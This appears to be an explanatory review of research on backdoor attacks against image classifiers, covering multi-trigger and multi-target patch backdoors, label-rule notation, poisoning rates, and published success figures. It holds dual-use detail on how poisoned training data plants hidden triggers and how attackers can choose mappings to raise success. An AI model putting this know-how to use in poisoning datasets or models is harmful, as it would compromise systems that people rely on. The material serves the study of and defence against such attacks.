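# Backdoors with several triggers or several target classes in image classifiers

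## How patch backdoors work and how triggers are linked to labels

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". A classifier with a hidden backdoor labels ordinary pictures correctly, but gives a wrong label chosen by an attacker when a picture carries a particular mark, called the trigger. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, list several kinds of trigger, including patches, faint patterns blended over the whole picture, natural objects such as glasses, and geometric distortions. The simplest is the patch, a small block of pixels pasted over part of the image.

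Most research on patches assumes one patch and one wrong label. An attacker can also make a network respond to several patches, or make one patch produce different wrong labels for different kinds of picture. Defences built for the simple case have difficulty with both variations, and researchers use confusingly overlapping names for them.

### How a few stamped images plant a backdoor

Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network computes a probability for each class from a picture, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label. A training algorithm sets the weights using a large collection of pictures with known labels. It uses a loss function to measure how far the network's outputs are from those labels, and changes the weights step by step to reduce the total loss. Nobody has to specify what each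 class looks like, because the weights come to encode whatever regularities in the training pictures help lower the loss.

An attacker can supply a false regularity. Suppose that someone takes a few hundred training pictures, pastes the same white square into the corner of each, and changes all their labels to "truck". The training set now holds clean cats with the label "cat" and stamped cats with the label "truck", and only the square separates the two groups. A network that ignores the square has to get one group wrong. A network that uses it can get both right, so the weights that give the lowest loss are weights that respond to the square. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, write the quantity that training minimises as a sum:

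total loss = average loss on clean images + average loss on stamped images

They describe this as learning the ordinary task and the backdoor task at once. With m triggers, the sum has one backdoor term for each trigger, so the network learns m + 1 tasks together.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the patch attack in *BadNets* (2017). They first consider an attacker who can choose the network's architecture. This attacker could build one network that classifies the image, a second that detects the patch, and a final layer that chooses between their outputs. But the user normally fixes the architecture, so the attacker has to find weights that make one ordinary network do both jobs.

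Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign experiment showed that such weights exist. They trained a detector for three classes of US sign (stop, speed limit, warning) and used a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored network labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. On clean signs its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. When they stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In the last layer that extracts visual features, they found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture, in effect forming a patch detector inside the network.

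### Terms and measures

The source class of a stamped image is its true class. The target class is the wrong class that the attacker wants the classifier to assign to it. In the example above, "cat" is the source class and "truck" the target class.

The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry a trigger. In the usual attack, which Abbasi and colleagues call dirty-label poisoning, the attacker also changes the labels of those images. Clean-label attacks keep the correct labels and work by other means. Li and colleagues used a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes with 50,000 training images. That rate covered ten triggers, so each trigger had 1% of the data, or 500 images. If the target also depends on the source class, each trigger has only about 50 images per source class. Two attacks with the same poisoning rate can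 therefore give the network very different numbers of examples for each association it has to learn. The rate also depends on whether stamped images replace the originals. Gu and colleagues added stamped copies to the training set and kept the originals, so choosing 10% of the images gave a final set in which about 9% had a stamp.

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network labels correctly. An attacker cares about it because it is the one thing a user is sure to check. In Gu and colleagues' setting, the user tests a delivered network on private held-out images and rejects it if its accuracy falls below a threshold. These images contain no triggers, so a backdoored network passes unless the backdoor lowers its clean accuracy below that threshold.

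The attack success rate is the share of test images with a trigger that receive the label the attacker intended. Including images that already belong to the target class inflates this rate. If the target is "truck" and the test set has ten equally common classes, a network with no backdoor can score nearly 10% by correctly labelling stamped pictures of real trucks. *Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) avoids this by testing each image only against target classes other than its own. Some authors also count any wrong label as a success, whether or not the attacker chose it, which changes what the rate measures.

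### Who the attacker may be

The attacker may be a data supplier. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, assume an attacker who can slip poisoned images into a training set but has no control over what happens afterwards. Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, similarly assume an attacker who can read and alter the whole training set but does not know the victim's network structure, loss function or training algorithm.

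The attacker may also be the party that trains the network. Training is expensive, so many users hand it to a cloud service or download a finished network. Gu and colleagues allow the trainer to do almost anything, including poisoning the data, changing the learning settings and writing weights by hand, as long as the network has the architecture the user asked for and is accurate enough. Doan, Lao and Li likewise give their attacker full access to the model. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022) adds a third kind of attacker, who modifies a network directly. Abbasi and colleagues describe extreme versions in which someone flips single bits in the memory of the device that runs the network.

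What a defender has to work with depends on whether the attacker supplies the training data or the trained network. *NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes both cases. A user who trains on bought data has the whole training set, including the poisoned images, but doesn't know which ones are poisoned. A user who receives a finished network has only the network and a small set of clean images, and so cannot filter out suspicious training images as the first user can. The attacker's options also differ. If the network fails to learn a complicated backdoor, an attacker who controls training can adjust it until the backdoor works, as Gu and colleagues did in some of their digit experiments, but an attacker who only supplies data cannot.

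### The label rule

So far the attacker has chosen a patch and a set of images to stamp. The remaining choice is the label that each stamped image gets. Number the classes from 0 to K − 1 and the triggers in any order, and write

g(k, y) = the target class for an image of source class y that carries trigger k.

This function, the label rule, amounts to a grid with one row per trigger and one column per source class, where the attacker chooses the class in each cell. Doan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use a function of y alone, which is enough for a single trigger. Adding k extends the notation to several triggers. With ten classes, there are 10^10 ways to fill the row for one trigger, and only ten of them put the same class in every cell.

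Those ten are the all-to-one backdoors, for which g(k, y) = t, a constant. The stamped image goes to class t whatever it shows.

In an all-to-all backdoor, a single trigger sends each source class to a different class. The usual choice is g(k, y) = (y + 1) mod K, where "mod K" wraps the count round so that the last class goes to class 0. In the standard order of the CIFAR-10 classes, a stamped cat becomes a deer, a stamped deer becomes a dog, and a stamped truck, the last in the list, becomes an aeroplane. This next-class pattern is only a convention. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) characterises all-to-all backdoors only as those in which stamped images from the same source class share a corresponding target class, and Wang and colleagues include random one-to-one assignments of sources to targets as well as cyclic ones.

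All-to-X is the general case for one trigger. The attacker divides the source classes into X groups and gives each group its own target class. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, X = 1 gives all-to-one and X = K gives all-to-all. Their example has three groups, with targets 2, 4 and 0.

A backdoor with one trigger per target has several triggers. The patch alone determines the target class, whatever the picture shows, so g(k, y) = t_k. Veldanda and colleagues built such a backdoor into a face recogniser, which labelled faces with a lipstick mark as person 1, those with an eyebrow mark as person 5 and those with sunglasses as person 8.

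The table applies each rule to a ten-class problem. The all-to-X row uses the three targets from Wang and colleagues with an arbitrary grouping (classes 0 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 9). The second-to-last column gives the number of target classes the whole backdoor can produce. The last column gives the number the attacker can reach from a single image by choosing among the available patches.

| Type | Label rule | Labels for stamped images of classes 0, 1, 2, … 9 | Targets in all | Targets for one image |
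|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | g(k, y) = 3 | 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 | 1 | 1 |
| All-to-all | g(k, y) = (y + 1) mod 10 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 0 | 10 | 1 |
| All-to-X, X = 3 | one target per group of classes | 4 4 4 4 0 0 0 2 2 2 | 3 | 1 |
| One trigger per target, three patches | g(k, y) = t_k | patch A: 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 2; patch B: 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 5; patch C: 8 8 8 8 8 8 8 8 8 8 | 3 | 3 |

The form of g determines what the network must learn. When g ignores y, the network only needs to detect the patch and can disregard the rest of the picture. When g depends on y, the network must also recognise what the picture shows, or at least which group it belongs to, and then give a different answer from its usual one. Errors in recognising the content therefore make the backdoor produce the wrong label. For example, if the network mistakes a stamped cat for a dog, the next-class rule yields "frog"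 instead of the "deer" the attacker wanted. When g depends on k, the network must tell the patches apart.

An attacker could combine the two kinds of dependence, for instance with nine patches that each shift the class by a different amount, from one to nine. The grid also allows narrower backdoors that affect only one source class, as in the attack on stop signs.

Calling a backdoor "multi-trigger" does not specify its label rule, because the number of triggers does not determine the number of targets. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li and colleagues put ten triggers into one network. In one arrangement, all ten triggers had the same target class. In another, all ten followed the next-class rule, so g depended on y but not on k.

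### Two meanings of "N-to-one"

An "N-to-one" backdoor has N triggers and one target class, but the term doesn't specify whether one trigger is enough to activate it. In the attack that Veldanda and colleagues call multi-trigger single-target, any one of three marks on a face makes the network label it as the same target person. Xue, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, use "N-to-One" for a backdoor that is meant to activate only when all N triggers are present. Their triggers are invisible marks in the red, green and blue channels of the image, but the same idea works with visible shapes. Veldanda and colleagues trained a network to respond to a red square and a yellow triangle together, and to ignore either shape alone.

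Here k stands for the set of triggers in the image instead of a single trigger. If any one trigger is enough, g(k, y) = t for every non-empty set. If all must be present, g(k, y) = t for the full set only, and g(k, y) = y for every smaller set, so the image keeps its correct label. Real networks follow the stricter rule only roughly. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Xue and colleagues, a single mark still worked on about a quarter of images, compared with 90% for all three together.

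A defender has to know which meaning applies. If the attack needs all N triggers, spoiling any one of them largely disables it. If any one trigger suffices, the defender has to deal with every trigger. Hou and colleagues present this requirement as the main advantage of their design, which gives each of N target classes M triggers that work independently.

Also, a rule that assigns one trigger to each target doesn't specify a label for images with more than one trigger. Suppose that patch A leads to class 2 and patch B to class 5, and someone stamps both on the same picture. The network's prediction then depends on its training and can be found only by testing.

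### Two meanings of "multi-target"

The term "multi-target" has the same problem. Hou and colleagues classify the next-class backdoor as a single-target attack, while Wang and colleagues treat it as the limiting case of attacks with multiple target classes. Both are right by their own definitions, which correspond to the last two columns of the table. Wang and colleagues get ten targets because they count those the backdoor produces over all images, whereas Hou and colleagues get one because they count only those that a single image can reach.

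Hou and colleagues illustrate why an attacker might want several target classes. A company controls its office doors by face recognition, and a thief wants to enter several managers' offices. The thief must pass for a different manager at each door, and so must be able to choose the target on the spot. One trigger per target makes this possible, because the thief can use a different patch for each manager. Doan and colleagues write the version that covers every class c as f(T(c, x)) = c. Here x is the image, c is the class that the attacker picks at test time, T adds the trigger for that class, and f is the backdoored network. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, call an attack that controls all target classes in this way a "universal backdoor".

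"One-to-N" belongs to the same family, although its name suggests a single trigger. In the first attack with this name, the "one" is a small square, and the N targets correspond to different strengths of pixel change inside it. Under the label rule, each strength counts as a separate trigger with its own value of k. Wang and colleagues likewise regard the attack as several all-to-one backdoors in one network.

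### An all-to-all patch offers no choice

Doan and colleagues note that, despite its name, the all-to-all backdoor can move images of each true class to only one target class. The all-to-all row in the table therefore has ten targets in total and one target per image.

If the thief at the office door used an all-to-all patch, the classifier would always identify the thief as the next person in the list. An attacker can still use the patch to produce any label, but only if they are free to choose the picture. For example, to make a CIFAR-10 classifier with the next-class rule answer "ship", they have to start with a picture of a horse. For an attacker who has to disguise a fixed object, an all-to-all patch is no more flexible than an all-to-one patch, and it is less convenient because the resulting label depends on the object.

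### A label drawn at random for each image is not a rule

An attacker could also stamp the training images and draw each one's label independently and uniformly at random from the K classes. No function g describes this, because two images with the same trigger and source class can get different labels. The network may memorise the labels of its training images, but that doesn't help it predict a label drawn the same way for a new image. Its prediction matches that label with probability 1/K, or 10% for ten classes, and more training or poisoning can't raise this.

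The network can still learn from such data to stop giving the right answer. Gu and colleagues tried this on traffic signs by giving each stamped sign a random incorrect label. Accuracy on stamped signs fell to 1.3%. They call this an untargeted attack, and the attacker could not predict which of the two wrong labels a given sign would receive.

The watermark study by Li, Bai and colleagues measured the effect more closely. They wanted a mark that would show whether someone had trained a network on their dataset, without giving anyone control over that network. They stamped 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with a small black-and-white square and drew each label uniformly from all ten classes. The success rate on test images was 92.30%. Success here can only mean any wrong label, so a network that guessed evenly among the ten classes would score 90%.

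Their second measure, prediction dispersibility, is the entropy of the labels that the network gives to the stamped images of each source class. Entropy is zero if all the labels agree and reaches its maximum, ln 10 or about 2.303, if they spread evenly over ten classes. An ordinary all-to-one patch scored 0.0000, while the random-label patch scored 2.2548, equivalent to an even spread over about nine and a half classes. On a 50-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, the spread was less even (2.7156 out of a possible 3.912, or about fifteen classes) but still far from a single target. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can use such a mark to steer the network's predictions, which was their goal.

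If the attacker draws a random target for each source class once and then keeps it, the result is an ordinary function g, which a network can learn, unlike labels drawn afresh for each sample. Papers may use "random" for either. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li and colleagues define a labelling mode called All2Random, in which each stamped sample gets a label from a random function. They report an average success rate of 86.40% for it on CIFAR-10, where a network could match fresh draws no more than 10% of the time. The figure makes sense if they drew one target per trigger and kept it fixed, or if they counted any wrong label as a success. The paper does not specify which, but the mode's stated purpose is to imitate several attackers who share no common target, which fits a fixed target for each trigger better. All2Random would then be the same as using one trigger per target.

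## One patch that moves every class to another class

In an all-to-all backdoor, the output class depends on the source class as well as the patch, so the network must still recognise what a stamped picture shows. The backdoor is therefore harder to learn than an all-to-one backdoor, and its success rate depends on the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures.

### Why detecting the patch is not enough

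A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities, with higher scores giving higher probabilities. The simplest thing a patch could do is add a fixed amount to each score. This works for an all-to-one backdoor, because if the patch adds enough to the "truck" score, the classifier classifies every stamped picture as a truck.

A fixed addition can't produce the next-class rule, however. Write b_cat for the amount that the patch adds to the cat score, b_deer for the amount it adds to the deer score, and so on. On a clean cat, the cat score is higher than the deer score, because the network labels the picture correctly. To turn the stamped cat into a deer, the patch has to add more to the deer score than to the cat score, so b_deer > b_cat. Stamped deer have to become dogs, so b_dog > b_deer. Going round the whole CIFAR-10 list gives

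b_cat < b_deer < b_dog < b_frog < b_horse < b_ship < b_truck < b_aeroplane < b_car < b_bird < b_cat,

which would make b_cat smaller than itself. The same contradiction arises for any rule that moves every class to a different target of its own, since following the targets from class to class eventually leads back to the start. The effect of the patch must therefore depend on what else is in the picture. The network could, for instance, have neurons that respond only to the patch and a cat together.

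For the all-to-all case, Gu and colleagues add a second copy of the classifier to their picture of a classifier and a separate patch detector. The first copy gives the ordinary labels, and the second gives each label shifted by one place. If the detector finds the patch, it selects the second copy's answer. Their experiment tested whether one ordinary network could learn weights that produce the same outputs.

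The two-copy design is wasteful because the second copy repeats all the work of recognising the picture. A trained network could instead use the same neurons to recognise clean and stamped pictures, and change only the last step for stamped ones. It would then need far fewer stamped examples than a network that learns a second classifier from scratch.

### The 2017 test on handwritten digits

Gu and colleagues ran the test on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Their small network had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image to detect local features, and two further layers that combine the results. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. When they added the trigger to an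 image of digit i, they labelled it i + 1.

The backdoored network mislabelled 0.48% of clean images and failed to give the shifted label on 0.56% of stamped ones. A network trained without the backdoor mislabelled 0.50% of clean images, so the backdoor did not reduce clean accuracy. The gap between 0.48% and 0.56% is about eight images in this test set.

They also trained 90 networks with a simpler backdoor, one for every way of turning one digit into another. The error on stamped images was never above 0.09% in these networks, about a sixth of the 0.56% for the all-to-all backdoor. In each network's training set, every stamped image had the same label, so the network could learn to produce that label without recognizing the digit. Most of the 0.56% is therefore probably due to the ordinary difficulty of recognizing handwritten digits, which the all-to-all backdoor still requires.

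When Gu and colleagues plotted the first-layer filters of the all-to-all networks, they found some that detect the pixel or the pattern. Their traffic-sign networks had no such filters, only the trigger-detecting neurons in a later layer. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the signs and the patches on them appearing at many sizes and angles. A digit network can detect the same few pixels in every image. The first-layer filters explain how the digit network detects the patch, but the experiment did not show where the network combines the patch with the digit.

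As Gu and colleagues raised the share of stamped images in the training set from 10% to 33% and then 50%, errors on stamped images fell and errors on clean images rose. A 10% share was enough for the attack to work.

### Why clean accuracy is roughly a ceiling

Suppose that the network handles a stamped image in two stages, first recognising the true class and then applying the label rule. If each class has its own target, a mistake in the first stage leads to the wrong target. The backdoor can succeed only on images that the network recognises correctly, so

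attack success rate ≤ share of stamped images recognised correctly.

A fixed patch hides a few pixels and contains no information about the rest of the picture. The network should therefore recognise stamped images about as well as clean ones, or slightly worse, which puts the right-hand side at or a little below clean accuracy. A network that labels 94% of clean pictures correctly should send at most about 94% of stamped pictures to the intended class.

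An all-to-one backdoor has no such ceiling, because recognition errors don't affect the answer. An all-to-X backdoor lies in between. If cats and dogs share a target, a network that mistakes a cat for a dog still gives the label the attacker wanted. The attack can then succeed only as often as the network places images in the right group, which is at least as often as it identifies the exact class.

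The argument is not a proof, because a network need not work in these two stages. A clean picture and its stamped version are different inputs, and a network can in principle process them in unrelated ways. In the two-copy design, the copy for stamped images could even be the more accurate one. Two errors can also cancel out. If the network fails to detect the patch on a stamped cat and also misclassifies the cat as a deer, it outputs "deer", which counts as a success.

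Small test sets can also make the order look reversed. Gu and colleagues reported lower error rates on stamped images than on clean ones for digits 1, 7 and 8. For digit 1, the rates were 0.18% on stamped images and 0.26% on clean ones. But MNIST has only about a thousand test images per digit, so each of these differences is roughly one image.

### Testing the ceiling with blurred images

In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) provide a more demanding test, although they use a different trigger for each image rather than a fixed stamp. A second network, the generator, produces these triggers, and they train the classifier to ignore any trigger made for a different image. Most of their experiments use one target class, but they also tried the next-class rule.

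On CIFAR-10, the all-to-all version had a success rate of 93.16%, slightly below its clean accuracy of 94.49%. Success was also slightly below clean accuracy on MNIST (98.47% against 99.46%) and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes (98.13% against 98.93%). With a single target class on CIFAR-10, success was 99.32%, above the clean accuracy of 94.65%. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, trained both versions again and averaged five runs. Success and clean accuracy were 92.88% and 94.10% for the all-to-all version, and 98.49% and 93.89% for the single-target version.

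These results fit the ceiling, but clean accuracy is so high that almost any result would. Nguyen and Tran also smoothed the test images or reduced the number of colour levels to see whether this would disable the backdoor. If all-to-all success depends on recognising the picture, it should fall along with clean accuracy, while single-target success need not. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent.

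| Test images | All-to-all: clean accuracy | All-to-all: success | One target: clean accuracy | One target: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.49 | 93.16 | 94.65 | 99.32 |
| Colours reduced to 3 bits | 86.56 | 85.38 | 85.81 | 98.76 |
| Light smoothing | 68.37 | 66.63 | 69.30 | 99.61 |
| Heavy smoothing | 34.76 | 35.29 | 35.24 | 99.67 |
| Colours reduced to 1 bit | 28.22 | 25.18 | 22.87 | 89.94 |

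As clean accuracy fell, all-to-all success stayed within about three percentage points of it, whereas the single-target backdoor kept working on images that the network could barely recognise. Under heavy smoothing, all-to-all success was half a point higher than clean accuracy. A difference that small could easily be chance, but clean accuracy is also only an approximate ceiling on all-to-all success.

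The test is imperfect evidence about patches because its generator uses the picture to create the trigger and trains together with the classifier. The trigger could therefore contain a hint about the true class, which a fixed patch cannot. Fixed patches still seem to have the same limit. When Li and colleagues trained a network on ten triggers, including a fixed patch under the next-class rule, the patch's success rate was 93.75% and the network's clean accuracy was 95.11%.

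### More targets need more stamped images

A network won't necessarily reach a high ceiling. Wang and colleagues measured how attack success changes with the number of target classes. Their study of all-to-X backdoors appeared in November 2025 and then at the AAAI conference in 2026. They stamped a 3×3 white square on CIFAR-10 images and trained ResNet18, a standard image classification network. They used the next-class rule for ten targets and assigned classes to targets at random for fewer.

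With a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the attack succeeded 87.8% of the time with one target class, less than 72% with two, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten. The success rates with several targets were far below their upper limit, the clean accuracy of about 92%.

Most of the shortfall comes from having too few examples. A rate of 0.2% means 100 stamped images out of 50,000. With one target, the network learns the same association from all 100, but with ten targets it has only about ten images for each pair of source and target. *UMD* (2023), a paper on detecting backdoors with several targets, describes such a backdoor as many separate source-to-target attacks that share one trigger, and the network has to learn each of these from its own examples.

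The gap between two and ten targets narrows quickly as poisoned examples are added, from nearly thirty points at a poisoning rate of 0.2% to about six at 0.5%. At the higher rate, Wang and colleagues measured success rates of 81.7% for two targets and 75.9% for ten. Success also no longer fell consistently as the number of targets rose, since eight targets with a random assignment did slightly worse (74.7%) than ten with the next-class rule.

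These figures also imply that the backdoored network recognises stamped images largely with features it learned from the clean ones, rather than learning a second classifier. A poisoning rate of 0.5% gives about 25 stamped images per class, and no ordinary network trained from scratch on 25 CIFAR-10 images per class would come close to 75.9% accuracy.

Wang and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers neglected backdoors with several targets because these attacks had low success rates. However, the six defences that Wang's team tried were mostly ineffective against them.

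### Why some mappings are easier to learn

The next-class rule follows the order in which a dataset lists its classes, and random assignments are also made without regard to what the pictures show. Wang and colleagues thought these arbitrary choices might explain much of the attack's low success rate. They divided the task into recognising which group a picture belongs to and giving that group's target, and argued that the choice of mapping affects both parts.

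The first part is easier when a group contains similar classes. An ordinary classifier already represents cats and dogs in similar ways, so a simple boundary can separate both from everything else, while a group of dogs and trucks needs a more complicated one. Similar groups also raise the ceiling described above, because a network's most common mistakes, such as taking a cat for a dog, then stay within a group and don't harm the attack.

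Wang and colleagues argue that the second part is easier when the target looks unlike the group. If stamped cats have to be classified as dogs, the network must learn to keep clean cats and dogs apart while labelling some very cat-like images as dogs. These two tasks interfere because cats and dogs share features. There is less interference when the target is trucks, which have little in common with cats.

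To measure how similar two classes are, Wang and colleagues trained a separate network, averaged its internal features over all the images in each class, and took the distance between the two averages. They then tested each half of the explanation separately.

For the grouping test, they generated 200 random ways of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups and trained a backdoored network on each, with a poisoning rate of 0.5%. They scored every grouping with the silhouette coefficient, a standard measure of how well clusters hold together. For class i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other classes in its group, and b(i) its average distance to the classes in the nearest other group. Then

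s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i)).

The coefficient is close to 1 if a class is much nearer to its own group than to the other, and negative if it is nearer to the other group. The average over all ten classes had a correlation of 0.514 with the attack success rate, so grouping quality accounts for about a quarter of the variation in success (0.514² ≈ 0.26). Only a few of the random groupings had high coefficients, so there is little data at the upper end of the relationship. This also helps to explain why random groupings tend to do poorly, since few of them put similar classes together.

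For the target test, Wang and colleagues used all-to-all backdoors, where every class is its own group, so grouping cannot affect the result. The total distance between sources and targets had a correlation of 0.416 with success. They regard this as support for their hypothesis, but caution that it is not statistically significant and that many other factors influence training. They do not state how many mappings they tried. With 23 or more, a correlation of 0.416 would be significant at the usual 5% level, so either they tried fewer or they use "significant" loosely to mean strong, and in both cases the correlation alone is weak evidence.

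Choosing the mapping deliberately gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues grouped similar classes and gave each group a distant target. Compared with the arbitrary mappings, this raised the success rate by 6.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 16.4 on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 14.1 on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), averaged over several poisoning rates and numbers of targets. They reported a largest single gain of 28 points. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy changed by less than half a point. The other two datasets probably gain more because their extra classes allow far more mappings, and an arbitrary one is less likely to be good.

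Consistent with the explanation, the average gain on CIFAR-100 also fell as the number of targets rose, from 25.8 points with ten targets to 17.5 with 50 and 5.7 with 100. With fewer targets the groups are larger, so choosing their members well can help more. When every class has its own target, there is nothing to group, and any gain has to come from the choice of targets. In that case the gains were nearly the same on all three datasets, at 5.8, 5.7 and 6.4 points.

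Wang and colleagues separated the two effects more directly in an ablation that removed one half of the method at a time, using CIFAR-100 and a poisoning rate of 2.5%. With 20 targets, replacing the chosen groups with random ones lowered success by 23.84 points, while replacing the chosen targets with random ones lowered it by only 0.83. With 100 targets, random targets lowered success by 7.09 points and random groups by less than one. Distance to the target therefore does seem to matter, despite the inconclusive correlation, but less than grouping unless there are many targets.

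For ten targets on CIFAR-10, which has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, the method chose a mapping that turns cats into ships, dogs into aeroplanes and trucks into birds. Eight of the ten classes cross between animals and vehicles, the most possible, and the other two, frog and horse, swap with each other. Under the usual next-class rule, only two classes cross (cars become birds, and horses become ships). Most experiments use this rule, which is close to the worst available by the distance criterion, so their results may understate how well an all-to-all backdoor can work.

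The choice of network used to compute the distances made little difference. When Wang and colleagues chose the mapping using a network with a different design or training algorithm, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 with five targets changed by at most 3.3 points. The similarity between classes seems to depend mainly on the pictures.

Even with a good mapping, the attack still needs enough poisoned images. In the same five-target experiments, success was 73.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, 83.1% at 0.4% and 87.7% at 1%, so it leveled off a little below clean accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet with a poisoning rate of 0.5%, which provides only two or three stamped images per class, neither the arbitrary mappings nor the chosen ones worked.

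### Local patches and patterns over the whole image

The trigger's shape also matters, because the network has to recognise the picture underneath it. Wang and colleagues tested patches against two patterns that cover the entire image, one of random pixels and one of regular waves, on CIFAR-10 with five targets. The patches had success rates of about 90%, while both whole-image patterns were below 80%. The paper gives the poisoning rate for this comparison as 0.1%, but the intended figure is probably 1%, because elsewhere the same white square and method had a success rate of only 73.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.2%.

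Their explanation is that a patch covers a small area and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, while a blended pattern changes every pixel and disturbs the features the network needs to identify the source class. This lowers the ceiling, because the network recognises a smaller share of stamped images, and the success rate falls with it. An all-to-one backdoor would suffer less because it doesn't need to identify the source class.

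This advantage may not hold for larger images. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so even a 3×3 square is fairly prominent. *UMD* reports experiments on Imagenette, a set of 224×224-pixel photographs in ten classes, with 200 stamped images per source class and randomly chosen targets. The patch worked when the backdoor affected three or five source classes but mostly failed with eight or ten, while a large X-shaped pattern worked in all of these cases. Li and colleagues, who trained several triggers together, likewise found that patches did better than whole-image patterns under the next-class rule on CIFAR-10, but worse on larger photographs at a 1% poisoning rate.

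A trigger for an all-to-all backdoor has to be easy for the network to detect and must also leave the picture recognisable. Whole-image patterns are easier to detect, while patches leave the picture more recognisable. A patch can meet both requirements on small images, but on a large photograph the network may have trouble learning to detect it at all, particularly when each source class has its own target and there are few examples for each class.

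## A separate patch for each target class

With one trigger per target, the network can predict the target class from the patch alone. But it has to distinguish the patches, and the poisoned images have to include examples of each one.

### Ignoring the picture and distinguishing the patches

Each patch can work like an all-to-one patch by adding enough to the score of its target class, so clean accuracy doesn't limit attack success.

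In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) gave each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs, its own patch. One of their networks labelled only 69.43% of clean photographs correctly, yet its patches had an average success rate of 100%. An all-to-all patch in the same network would probably fail on about three photographs in ten.

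The difficulty lies in designing patches that identify the target class. In an all-to-one backdoor, the network only has to detect whether the patch is there. With N targets, the trigger must also carry at least log₂ N bits of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), which is two bits for four targets and about ten for a thousand. The designs below differ mainly in how they encode this information, which largely determines how many targets they can reach.

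### The strength of one square

Mingfu Xue and three co-authors published the One-to-N attack in 2022. The attacker selects the target class by varying how strongly they change a small square in the bottom right corner of the image. The attacker needs access only to the training data.

Hou and colleagues wrote their own version because the original code was not available, and tested it with four targets. It succeeded on 99.61% of MNIST images, 88.20% of images from ten ImageNet classes, 87.35% of CIFAR-10 images and 76.34% of GTSRB traffic signs. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.76%, about four percentage points below that of a network without a backdoor. On the other three datasets, it fell by two points or less.

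MNIST is probably the easiest case for the network because the corner of a digit image is always black. The brightness of the square therefore depends only on the size of the change. In a photograph, the corner may be light or dark, so a small change to a light corner can produce the same brightness as a large change to a dark one.

Adding targets makes the steps between strengths smaller. A pixel in a standard image has 256 levels per colour, so four strengths can be about 60 levels apart, but a hundred strengths must be less than three levels apart. *FFCBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested One-to-N with every class as a target and a poisoning rate of 20%. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 42.0% or 58.4% of the time, depending on the network. On sets of 90 animal classes and 100 ImageNet classes, it succeeded between 6% and 12% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by six to ten points. Doan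 and colleagues put the design's practical limit at four targets.

### Colour channels

In the N-to-N attack of Xue and colleagues, the attacker hides a short binary message in the red, green or blue channel of the image, and the channel determines the target class. This limits the attack to three targets, but the network doesn't have to distinguish small differences in trigger strength.

At a poisoning rate of 10%, the average success rate on CIFAR-10 was 93.04% for red, 95.09% for green and 93.95% for blue. On ten classes from Tiny-ImageNet, the averages were between 91.55% and 93.29%, although single runs ranged from 83.89% to 100%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.26 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.18 on Tiny-ImageNet. The attacker again needs only the training data.

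The N-to-One attack uses the same three marks, and all three must be present to activate the backdoor reliably. Xue and colleagues made three copies of each chosen image, put a mark in one channel of each copy, and gave all the copies the same target label. They did not train the network on images with all three marks or teach it to ignore incomplete sets, yet the marks worked far better together than alone.

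This would happen if each mark added a small, fixed amount to the target class's score, so that one mark was seldom enough to overtake the true class but three usually were. The strict rule would then depend on the model learning each mark only weakly, and heavier poisoning might make single marks work. Xue and colleagues tried poisoning rates of 1% to 5% for N-to-One and up to 18% for N-to-N, which fits this explanation.

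### Hidden pictures of the target class

In the M-to-N attack, Hou and colleagues encode the target as a picture of the target class. They choose M training images from each of N target classes, convert them to greyscale, and train a separate network to hide them inside other images. Hiding any one of a class's M images in an input is meant to activate the backdoor for that class.

The largest test on CIFAR-10 used 50 triggers, ten for each of five target classes. The attack success rate was 99.88%, and clean accuracy was 93.94%, against 94.69% for a network without a backdoor. The same arrangement gave 99.77% success on GTSRB and 95.49% on MNIST. On the ten ImageNet classes, two triggers for each of five targets gave 98.80% success, with clean accuracy down from 99.01% to 96.60%. Hou and colleagues also report success above 95% at a poisoning rate of 2%, but that test had a single target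 class, so it doesn't show how much poisoned data five targets need.

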